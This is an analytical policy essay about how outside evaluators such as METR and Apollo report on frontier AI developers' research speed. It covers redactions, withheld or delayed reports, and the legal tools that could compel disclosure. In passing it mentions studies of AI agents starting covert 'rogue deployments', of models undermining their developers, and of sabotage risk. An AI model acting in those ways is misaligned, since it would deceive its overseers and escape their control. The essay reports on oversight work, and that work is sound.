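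Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said the evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and established a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

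Neither reply flatly contradicts the two sources. Anthropic objected that the account did not describe "all" its talks, and said openly that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's denial was about approving the full text, which leaves open whether it wanted to approve parts. But the sources were anonymous and may have been close to one side of a negotiation, where people often start by asking for more than they expect to get.

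Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR's embedded evaluators on 15 October. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Reuters quotes METR as saying that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work".

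CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may redact under this arrangement. That is much narrower than "any non-public information", the rule for the 11-week assessment, which METR was still carrying out at the time. Under the narrower rule, Anthropic would have had trouble justifying the removal of a headcount figure, for example, because headcount is in none of the three categories. But the published list may be incomplete, and if the contract defines "architecture" to include anything about how Anthropic trains its models, the company could still redact much of the evidence about research speed.

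New evaluators have the weakest publication rights, and readers have the least reason to trust them because they have no record of publishing unwelcome findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of one chapter of the August Risk Report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient in its first review. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by promising the better terms after a fixed period, regardless of what SecureBio finds in the first review.

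Evaluators proposed their own minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter supporting them. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, named independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. It didn't explain how such evaluations should work, so each evaluator still had to negotiate with each company.

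### The argument for redaction

Anthropic's main public defence of its redactions is the statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish that appears in ETV Bharat. His argument has three premises:

1. The details of what drives Anthropic's speed-up are commercially sensitive.
2. If Anthropic published them, other developers could use them to go faster.
3. Faster progress by other developers would make the risks that worry METR worse.

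The details are almost certainly commercially sensitive. For example, if Anthropic has found a training method that saves a third of its compute, a rival that copied it could save as much. But this shows only that publication would harm Anthropic commercially. The public has no particular interest in protecting one company's lead, and information about research speed may be commercially valuable for the same reason that it matters for safety. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

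Anthropic also had a financial interest in what readers learned, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors might have paid less if the full report had revealed a weakness, or more if it had revealed a large advantage. There's no public evidence that this influenced the redactions, and Anthropic let METR publish conclusions that seem awkward for a company calling for a slowdown.

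Some passages would help other developers more than others if published. A description of a training method could be almost enough for a rival to reproduce it. Rivals couldn't reproduce recent gains just from reading that 60% of them came from better data, but they could use that figure to decide where to assign their researchers. They would probably gain very little from learning whether Anthropic's research staff grew by 20% or 30%. Rivals may also already know some of the secrets, because researchers change employers and different teams often have similar ideas.

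McCandlish's general reason may therefore apply to some redactions but not others. Only someone who has read the redacted passages can tell, and METR, which has read them, isn't free to describe all of them clearly.

The claim that faster rivals increase risk fits METR's own view of speed, since faster progress leaves less time to build safeguards. A closer race could also make the leading company less willing to pause. But if rapid progress is dangerous, lawmakers and the public also have a strong reason to know how fast Anthropic is moving and why. Better evidence might persuade governments to slow the whole industry, so publication could reduce the overall risk even if it helped some rivals for a while.

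So even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that Anthropic was right to redact as much as it did. That depends on how much each passage would help rivals and how much it would help the public check METR's conclusions. For example, Anthropic should publish a passage that would save a rival two days of work but would settle whether Anthropic had crossed its safety threshold. It should withhold a passage that would save a rival six months but would only add detail to a finding nobody disputes.

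McCandlish accepts there is a tradeoff. He believes Anthropic made the right decision but says the company is still assessing the pros and cons. He doesn't estimate how much the redacted details would speed up other developers. Anthropic is also poorly placed to judge the tradeoff impartially, because it bears most of the commercial harm from publishing a passage, while everybody shares the benefit of a better check.

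METR has judged redactions like these before, in documents that Anthropic wrote. After reading the unredacted text of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions on four criteria: their scope, whether METR agreed with the public reasons for them, whether they reasonably balanced the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency, and how much the missing information mattered. In a review of an earlier sabotage report, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked, which counts in Anthropic's favour. Someone other than METR would have to make the same judgement about METR's own November report.

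### Ways to publish more without publishing everything

McCandlish's argument is about what rivals might read. It gives no reason to withhold the full report from someone who can be trusted not to pass it on, and it is a weaker argument against publishing facts less precisely. Companies and assessors could use several arrangements between publishing the full report and publishing only its conclusion.

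The easiest option is a redaction log, a public list that describes each removal. METR's table of evidence that it could and could not discuss is a partial version, as is Sato's list for GPT-5. A fuller log would give the length of each missing passage, the company's reason for removing it, and whether the passage supports a higher or a lower estimate. If readers knew that five redacted analyses supported an estimate above 2x and four supported one below it, they would be much less likely to assume that all the secret evidence was alarming. But a log can't help with evidence that was never in the report, and METR found some of its redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

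Coarse ranges would let readers do some of the calculations themselves. Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency used to improve 3x a year and now improves 7x a year. If the company publishes the new figure only as a range of 5x to 12x, readers can calculate that the pace has risen by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 on a logarithmic scale (ln 5 ÷ ln 3 and ln 12 ÷ ln 3). They can rule out a constant pace, but they can't tell whether the pace has doubled.

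A better-chosen range would tell readers more while potentially revealing less. Doubling the pace would raise the yearly efficiency gain from 3x to 9x (3 × 3), so the company could say only whether its figure is above or below 9x. The assessor should choose the boundaries before anyone looks at the data, since a company could otherwise choose a range wide enough to include both the reassuring answer and the worrying one. Substitute names similarly let readers follow each model through a report without learning what the company's staff call it. According to The Indian Express, METR referred to Anthropic's unreleased models by names such as Model 3, which it understood to differ from the internal codenames.

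A second assessor who reads the full text could tell the public whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. The text is about 100 pages long, so this would take days or weeks instead of another 11-week assessment, and only a few more people would learn the secrets. The best candidate would be a qualified researcher who had publicly expected little acceleration. If such a person read everything and agreed with METR, outsiders would have good reason to be more confident in the conclusions. The second assessor would still see only the evidence METR had collected, so they might not notice a missing model or experiment.

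A government body could hold a full copy. Unlike a second assessor, it could use the evidence to write rules or decide whether a company had broken them. METR has suggested sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, an AI-written summary. METR also recognised that disclosure could give developers a reason to avoid looking for risks. thezvi thinks the US Congress should want to see the full report on Anthropic. Officials would need technical staff to interpret a full copy and secure systems to store it, and the public would have to trust the government as well as METR.

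None of these arrangements settles what happens when an assessor thinks a redaction is unjustified. METR's embedded evaluators may object in public, but readers who can't see the passage would have little basis for judging who is right. An independent referee could read it and decide, perhaps using METR's four criteria. The two sides should choose the referee before the work begins, when neither knows which passages will be disputed, and set a deadline of a week or two so that a dispute can't delay the report. A company may refuse to let an outsider order the release of its secrets, but a referee with no binding power could still say publicly, for example, that 30 of 40 redactions were reasonable and ten were not.

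Delayed release can work because a company has much less reason to hide a method once competitors have found it for themselves. METR's data included Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would perform. If Anthropic published those forecasts after the model came out, readers could check their accuracy and adjust their trust in the next assessment. To make later changes detectable, METR could immediately publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered a single word. Delay is much less useful for urgent decisions, because evidence that arrives a year late can't help anyone decide whether to slow down now.

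For the November report, Anthropic could probably have adopted the redaction log, the well-chosen ranges and the second reader with little harm to its business. A referee and a government copy would need more preparation, but they would matter more if an assessor and a company seriously disagreed.

### What publication rights do not secure

Even an assessor who is free to publish anything can depend heavily on the company. Michael Wagner (2023) described such a case in *Independence by permission*, an article in Science. Meta had worked with outside academics on research about the 2020 US election, studying how its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, affected users. Wagner, a communication scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur.

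The academics had the final say over their papers, and Meta had agreed that disliking a result was not grounds for blocking it. Wagner judged the work rigorous and trustworthy, but argued that the project should not be a model for future collaborations because the academics were independent only by Meta's permission. Meta's employees handled the raw data and understood how the company's systems stored it. The academics relied on these employees to tell them what they could study, and couldn't ask for data they didn't know existed.

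METR was in a similar position at Anthropic. It relied on two employees to collect data and run analyses, agreed to keep some subjects out of its interviews, and in a few cases did not receive information it considered relevant. If METR had been free to publish all 100 pages, outsiders could have checked its reasoning and perhaps found mistakes. They still wouldn't have known what was in the records Anthropic never showed METR, and METR would still have needed Anthropic's permission to come back and look.

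## When a promised report is delayed, cut or withheld

A company that controls an assessor's access can also influence whether a report is ever published. Readers of METR's November assessment at least knew that it existed and that Anthropic had cut parts of it. Other reports may be withheld without the public knowing they exist.

### Five ways to end up without a usable report

| What happened | What an outsider sees | Example |
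|---|---|---|
| Nobody commissioned a report | Nothing | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August Risk Report |
| The company or the assessor stopped midway | Nothing, or an announcement that no report follows | METR's pilot with four developers in early 2026 let companies leave like this |
| The assessor finished, but the report stayed private | Nothing, or an announcement that no report follows | METR wrote a private report for each company in the pilot |
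| The report came out after the decision it could have informed | A report whose dates show the delay, if the outsider knows when the company decided | METR's review of the models Anthropic had in July came out in November |
| The company cut the evidence | A report with gaps, if the assessor may mention them | METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic |

When no report appears, an outsider can't tell whether nobody ordered one, somebody stopped it, or it was finished but withheld. A company that never commissioned a review may not know how fast its research is going, while a company that withholds a finished report knows what the assessor found. thezvi was able to point out the missing August review only because it was public knowledge that the Trust could request one. He would have asked for one next time "at minimum".

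Reports on research speed go out of date quickly. A developer that gains 28.5 index points a year gains about 5.5 points in ten weeks, or roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A ten-week-old assessment may therefore describe models that can handle tasks only half as long as the newest ones can. METR published its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report on 8 May, more than two months after February ended. But long delays aren't inevitable, since METR published its 11-week assessment a week after finishing it.

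Readers are least likely to notice a cut when the remaining text reads smoothly. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research. The company was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

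The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the doubt about that guess and gave no sign of the omission. A reader would have taken it to mean that the company was safely below a doubling.

### The silent exit in METR's pilot

In its *Frontier Risk Report* of 19 May 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The companies also gave METR non-public information about trends in the pace of progress, though research speed was not the report's main subject.

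The companies first gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company approved which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Until a company approved any of those facts, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. A company could therefore read METR's private findings about it before deciding whether to stay.

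Outsiders don't know whether any company withdrew. If six had joined and the two with the weakest monitoring had withdrawn, readers would have seen the same four names and might have concluded that the industry's monitoring was better than it was.

METR says it offered the silent exit because its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. For the same reason, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it didn't design the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

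Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is good practice. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because a similar report on research speed would not tell readers which developer was accelerating most. The option to withdraw unnoticed may also have affected the redactions, since it strengthens a company's position when it argues about a passage. METR doesn't say that any company threatened to withdraw.

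In return, the companies had no right to approve METR's public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed approval for the whole text. Still, a commenter on METR's post had a point in writing that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

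### What silence shows

How strongly a company's silence suggests that it has something to hide depends mostly on whether people know there was a report to publish. People often assume that it does when no report appears.

Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company's research is fast, meaning that its pace has at least doubled. Suppose also that a company which has commissioned a review publishes it 40% of the time if its research is fast and 90% of the time if it isn't. Silence then follows in 60% of the fast cases and 10% of the others. If outsiders know about the review and it doesn't appear, the probability that research is fast becomes:

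(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

Now suppose outsiders think there was only a one-in-five chance that the company commissioned a review. If it didn't, silence is certain. The chance of silence is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 if research is fast and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 if it isn't, so the probability becomes:

(0.5 × 0.92) / (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.82) ≈ 53%

Silence has told them almost nothing. Even moderate doubt about whether a review existed removes much of the information:

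| Chance that the company commissioned a review | Probability of fast research after silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 86% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 20% | 53% |

The main argument for a public register of commissioned reviews is that it would help outsiders notice when a promised report is delayed, cut or withheld. Each entry could give the company, the assessor, the question, the start date and the report's due date. METR already has a dated list of its published assessments, but a review that never came out wouldn't be on it. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they begin for much the same reason: trials with disappointing results otherwise tend to go unpublished.

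A register might also lead companies to publish more. Once readers treat known silence as a sign of fast research, a company whose research is not fast has a good reason to publish. If such companies published 99% of the time, known silence would raise the probability that a company's research is fast to about 98%.

However, these results depend on several assumptions that could easily be wrong:

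- Companies publish less often when their research is fast. A company that wants to impress investors might do the opposite. If one swaps the 40% and the 90%, known silence lowers the probability of fast research to 14%. Anthropic let METR publish a finding of a doubled pace, so it is not obvious that companies generally hide speed.
- The decision to commission a review doesn't depend on speed. If 10% of fast companies and 30% of the others commission one, unexplained silence raises the probability to 57%. If the percentages are the other way round, silence lowers it slightly, to 49%.
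- Nothing else stops reports. If staff shortages, security incidents and the like prevent 30% of all the reports that companies would otherwise publish, known silence gives 66% instead of 86%.
- The report has had time to appear. If only half of the reports that will eventually come out have done so by a certain week, known silence in that week gives 59%.
- Outsiders would notice the report if it came out.

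A register would directly solve only the problem of not knowing whether a review exists, though including due dates would help with timing too. It couldn't show why a company had stayed silent, and a company could avoid it by asking for an informal review. To prevent that, assessors would have to refuse unregistered work, at least for questions as important as this one.

### Anthropic's promised analysis

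In his response to METR's assessment on 5 November 2026, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic planned to share its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks". The report would describe the company's position under its Responsible Scaling Policy and new steps to strengthen safety and security, according to his post, which ETV Bharat reproduces. Searches have not found the report.

McCandlish's wording would make it hard to call any publication date late. "The coming weeks" could mean two weeks or ten, and he wrote of a plan, which is weaker than a commitment. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. People who wanted to read the analysis before then would have needed it within a fortnight, which McCandlish hadn't promised.

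He also made the promise in a social media post. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the company's formal rules for Risk Reports, including their timing, publication and outside review. Anthropic could add a regular speed analysis to these rules, with a due date. If it keeps the six-month interval between its February and August reports, the next Risk Report will come out in February 2027 and give the company another chance to state its position.

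Even if readers knew that Anthropic had decided not to publish the analysis, the 86% from the example would not apply. They already have METR's estimate that the pace has roughly doubled, so they would learn little from Anthropic's silence about whether its research is fast. They would mainly lack the company's answer on the threshold, and perhaps the 2025 scores that could settle the dispute over the baseline.

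### Other reports that came late or not at all

Companies have rarely promised reports on research speed, so the clearest examples of late or missing reports concern safety tests. Google and OpenAI told the Biden White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about its safety testing, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

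For weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model but not yet written up the results, or had not tested it. Some people argued that the commitment didn't require companies to publish a report on the same day they released a model. They may have been right about Google, since the promise contained no deadline.

METR has called its plan to repeat its pilot in late 2026 tentative, which is honest because the work depends on several companies' cooperation. But that also makes the plan another promise that would be hard to call broken. If no second report appears, outsiders won't know whether METR changed its priorities or the companies declined.

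In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely continuations. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI asked other developers to publish the same figures and proposed using them to monitor the pace of progress. These figures would miss improvements from reinforcement learning. But if developers published them every quarter, everyone would notice a missing quarter without an assessor having to announce it.

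### Remedies that need no new law

Companies and assessors could agree to contract terms that make missing reports easier to notice. Every such term has drawbacks, and a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to give the assessor access.

The easiest remedy is to announce the scope and dates before the work begins. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, published an unusually clear plan. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish one report on whether training rewards models for undermining their developers, and another on evaluations, internal use of the models, and whether OpenAI could detect such behaviour. Both will list questions that Apollo couldn't assess.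 If only one report comes out, readers of the announcement will know that the other is missing.

A fixed deadline can force an assessor to publish a premature conclusion. METR changed its mind several times about Anthropic's bottlenecks as it received more data, and an earlier deadline could have led it to publish a view it later dropped. A company might also negotiate a narrow scope to exclude awkward questions. To reduce these problems, the assessor could extend the deadline once, with a stated reason, and publish the questions the company refused to include.

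The assessor could show where a report is stuck by posting a one-line notice each month, such as "collecting data", "with the company for redaction" or "stopped". If a report had been with the company for three months, readers would know whom to ask. The notices take little work, but they could reveal more than the company wants. Anthropic is now a listed company, and investors might sell its shares on reading that a safety review had stopped, even if the assessor had run out of staff. The company would probably want its lawyers to approve each notice, which could delay the notices too. The assessor and the company could avoid most of these problems by agreeing on a fixed set of phrases at the start.

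Under release by default, a company could not block a report by never finishing its review. The company might have 30 days to mark confidential passages, after which the assessor could publish everything else. METR used a mild form of this in its pilot when it sent companies the draft to notify them, not to ask for approval, although they had already approved the confidential facts in it. A company under time pressure might mark far too much, or overlook a real secret that the assessor then publishes. It would be safer to release only the main conclusions after 30 days and allow more time to review the evidence. Readers would then have a partial report on time, which is usually better than a full one that arrives after the decision it was meant to inform.

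With the right to announce a withdrawal, an assessor would no longer have to leave silently. Apollo has a related right at OpenAI. It cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The right to announce withdrawals would probably discourage some companies from taking part. Suppose six developers would join a pilot that let them leave silently, and two would then leave, but only three would join if the assessor could announce withdrawals. The pilot with silent exits would produce findings on four companies instead of three. METR's choice to allow them was therefore defensible for a pilot, when no company knew what to expect. A compromise would be to publish only how many companies started and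 how many finished. METR would have needed only one sentence to do this, though with so few frontier developers, people might guess who had left.

Finally, the contract could require the assessor to give the full report directly to the company's board, whether or not it is published. Managers could then no longer shelve a finding without the directors' knowledge. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could also receive a copy. The public would learn nothing from this unless the company also confirmed the date the board received the report. Directors may share the managers' interest in keeping bad news private. A written warning could also count against the company in a later lawsuit, so some companies might prefer never to commission the review.

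There is a realistic risk that companies will refuse, because they have already retreated from broader promises of access. On 2 December, thezvi credited developers for letting evaluators in but wrote that they were not providing the full employee-like access they had promised, partly because protecting their intellectual property made such access expensive and annoying. Stricter publication terms would give them another reason to limit access.

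Assessors could start by insisting on announced publication dates, standard status notices and a count of withdrawn reports, none of which requires a company to reveal how it trains its models. They would have more bargaining power if they all insisted on the same terms, since a company could otherwise choose whichever assessor asked for least. But they cannot stop a new firm from offering easier terms, and a company can always forgo outside review.

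## What the law can compel

A developer can refuse an assessor's terms, but it can't lawfully ignore a valid demand from a regulator, a court or Congress. AI laws mostly address catastrophic risk, though, so officials can usually learn about research speed only where it affects that risk.

| Instrument | Does it reach internal research speed? | Who sees the records? | What must the company publish? | What follows a refusal or a false statement? |
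|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Only as part of a risk assessment | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in summary | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | A safety framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
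| EU AI Act | Possibly, for models on the European market | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Summaries of safety documents, where needed, if the company signed the Code of Practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Through risk assessments that cover internal use | A licensed assessor and the Commerce Department | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
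| White House accord | Only if the company agrees | Whoever the company chooses | Nothing | No penalty under the accord |
| Securities law | If the facts matter to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and courts in a lawsuit | Some facts that matter to investors | Damages, fines or prosecution |
| Congressional subpoena | Yes, if Congress has a legislative purpose | The committee | Nothing, but the committee may publish | A contempt case, or prosecution for lying |

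### State laws

SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. A company could comply without mentioning the speed of its research. METR, for example, found that the risk at Anthropic was low and that the pace of research there had roughly doubled. A summary could truthfully report the low risk and leave out the doubling. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders wouldn't notice the omission.

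The law also requires a company to follow the safety framework it publishes, so a speed threshold in that framework would have legal force. But thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking a promise that appears only in the policy would not in itself violate SB 53, although lying about it might.

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53, and neither law requires an outside audit. Illinois' SB 315 does, but only from 2028. If its auditors check each company against its own framework, they will examine research speed only where the company has chosen to write about it.

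Two California bills deal with the assessors. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, the state would designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. A developer that refused certification would only go without that defence. Under the 2025 version of AB 1405, AI auditors would have to enrol with the state, and people could report their misconduct. Both bills would help readers decide whether to trust an assessor, but neither would require developers to give assessors access.

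### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, ask for its source code and appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer as well as for a refusal.

These are strong powers, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The definition may therefore exclude Anthropic's unreleased models, which raised METR's estimate above Anthropic's own.

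The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to covering the speed of research. It lists the ability to automate AI R&D among the capabilities that companies should consider. It also asks signatories, who include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. If a company first estimates 24 months, and a year later estimates another six, the expected date is now six months earlier. The Commission could ask why, but the public would see a summary at most.

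### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would leave stronger state laws in force, but that she had not released the full text as of 29 November. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

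The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would require two levels of outside review. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own framework. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a government-licensed assessor to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

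Several of the licensed assessor's terms would fix problems that METR had at Anthropic:

- The developer would have to provide the unredacted records, staff and systems that the assessor reasonably needs, which Anthropic did not always do for METR.
- The assessor would report at least every six months, to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't keep a finding from the government.
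- The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.
- It could redact only what it reasonably needs to, for reasons such as trade secrets or security, and would have to describe and justify each redaction. The department could read the full text and rule on a disputed passage within 30 days.
- If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the assessor would have seven days to report it.

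Anthropic could probably still hide from the public most of what it removed from METR's report, since the causes of its speed-up are plausibly trade secrets. But a government department would have the full version. The public couldn't get that version through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts these reports.

The bill's definitions and audit duties don't mention research speed. An assessor could examine speed when judging the safeguards, for example by checking whether a safeguard that takes six months to build will be ready before the next model. But an assessor who ignored speed might also comply with the bill. The bill also protects licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence.

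The bill would let the government see more than it could act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that officials could "still only act on large events". The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use only over an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A doubled pace of research would not meet that test by itself. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding.

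Even if the law passed quickly, it could be 18 months before the largest developers had to hire an assessor. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the developers would have a year to hire an assessor after the department licensed the first one. In those 18 months, at 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic would make as much progress as it used to make in nearly three years.

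OpenAI has endorsed the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It has also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Anthropic and other companies, but the accord can't force anyone to open their records. If a company falsely advertised that it was following the accord, regulators might be able to pursue it under ordinary laws against deceiving customers.

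### Securities law

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made it riskier for the company to make false claims about the speed of its research. In the filing for its share offering, the company told investors that it had postponed pretraining and "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. If an important statement in such a filing is false, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

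But investors' damages depend on their losses. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they traded at about $98.85 on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Investors who still held shares at that price would have had little or nothing to claim under this rule, even if the statement about the delay had been false. Those who sold when the price dipped below $83 the week before might have had a case. The SEC can investigate and subpoena records even when no investor has lost money.

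Securities fraud rules also cover what a listed company's executives write in essays and social media posts. If Amodei had knowingly invented the 14-day waiting period he announced on 30 November, and investors would have considered it important, he and Anthropic could be liable. The risk of liability makes invention less likely, but it gives little protection against vague or incomplete statements. Anthropic doesn't have to publish its acceleration factor merely because investors would find it interesting. It mainly has to keep its other statements from being misleading and provide whatever the SEC's forms require.

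### A congressional subpoena

thezvi thinks Congress should want to see METR's full report on Anthropic, and a committee could demand it from either organisation. A confidentiality contract is no defence against a valid subpoena, and trade secrets don't automatically get an exemption. The committee could read the report in private or vote to publish parts of it.

The November elections made a subpoena more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. It isn't clear which committee would lead. A House subpoena issued in December would lapse when the new Congress begins, so starting before January would have little point.

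If Anthropic refused, the full House or Senate could vote to hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so a prosecution may be unlikely. Congress could go to court instead, but the report might no longer be useful by the time the court ruled. The two sides would probably negotiate a private reading of the report.

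A subpoena also works best on a document that already exists. Congress could get the 100 pages that METR wrote in October 2026, but they would not cover later models. If companies expected subpoenas, some might stop commissioning candid reports. A committee could reduce this risk by letting a few members and technical staff read the report without taking copies.

### Protection for staff who speak to assessors

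Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn said the company had linked the dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Existing laws offer little protection for such contact.

SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. A private assessor such as METR is not on this list. If a company punished an employee for warning METR, she probably wouldn't have a claim under SB 53, though she might if she had given the same warning to her manager.

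Since the listing, Anthropic's staff also have federal protection when they report suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor, and a confidentiality agreement can't stop them from going to the SEC. That protection could cover a report of a false statement to investors about research speed, but it would not cover a researcher who tells an assessor in an ordinary interview that the official baseline looks wrong.

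The federal FRONTIER Act may protect whistleblowers less than an earlier draft of the broader Great American AI Act. That draft, from June, would have banned retaliation against them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such ban, although the bill would give assessors access to a developer's staff. Congress could add a clause protecting anyone who answers a licensed assessor's questions in good faith, and states could do the same. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would protect AI company employees who disclose problems, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

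### Why a speed limit needs a legal measure of speed

All of these rules concern information, but some people want the law to slow research down. IFP warns that "pacing" is a vague term that could cover many policies. It recommends that governments specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies that exceed a threshold to move staff and compute to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. Research below the thresholds could still go much faster than it does today.

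A legal limit on the pace of AI research should be set at a level where a regulator could prove a violation in court. Suppose a law forbade developers to improve their models at more than twice their earlier pace. METR's estimate of 1.9x for Anthropic implies only about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2x. A regulator in a civil case usually has to show that a violation is more likely than not, so it would lose. If the limit were 1.5x, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, the same estimate would imply about a 97% chance of a violation.

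Anthropic's lawyers would then dispute the baseline, since a faster baseline might lower the estimate to about 1.6x, barely over the limit. The law would therefore have to specify in advance the scale, the baseline period, the list of models and the acceptable level of uncertainty.

### Amodei's proposals

In his November essay, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the auditing principle, the government could block models it considered unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under the pacing principle, companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

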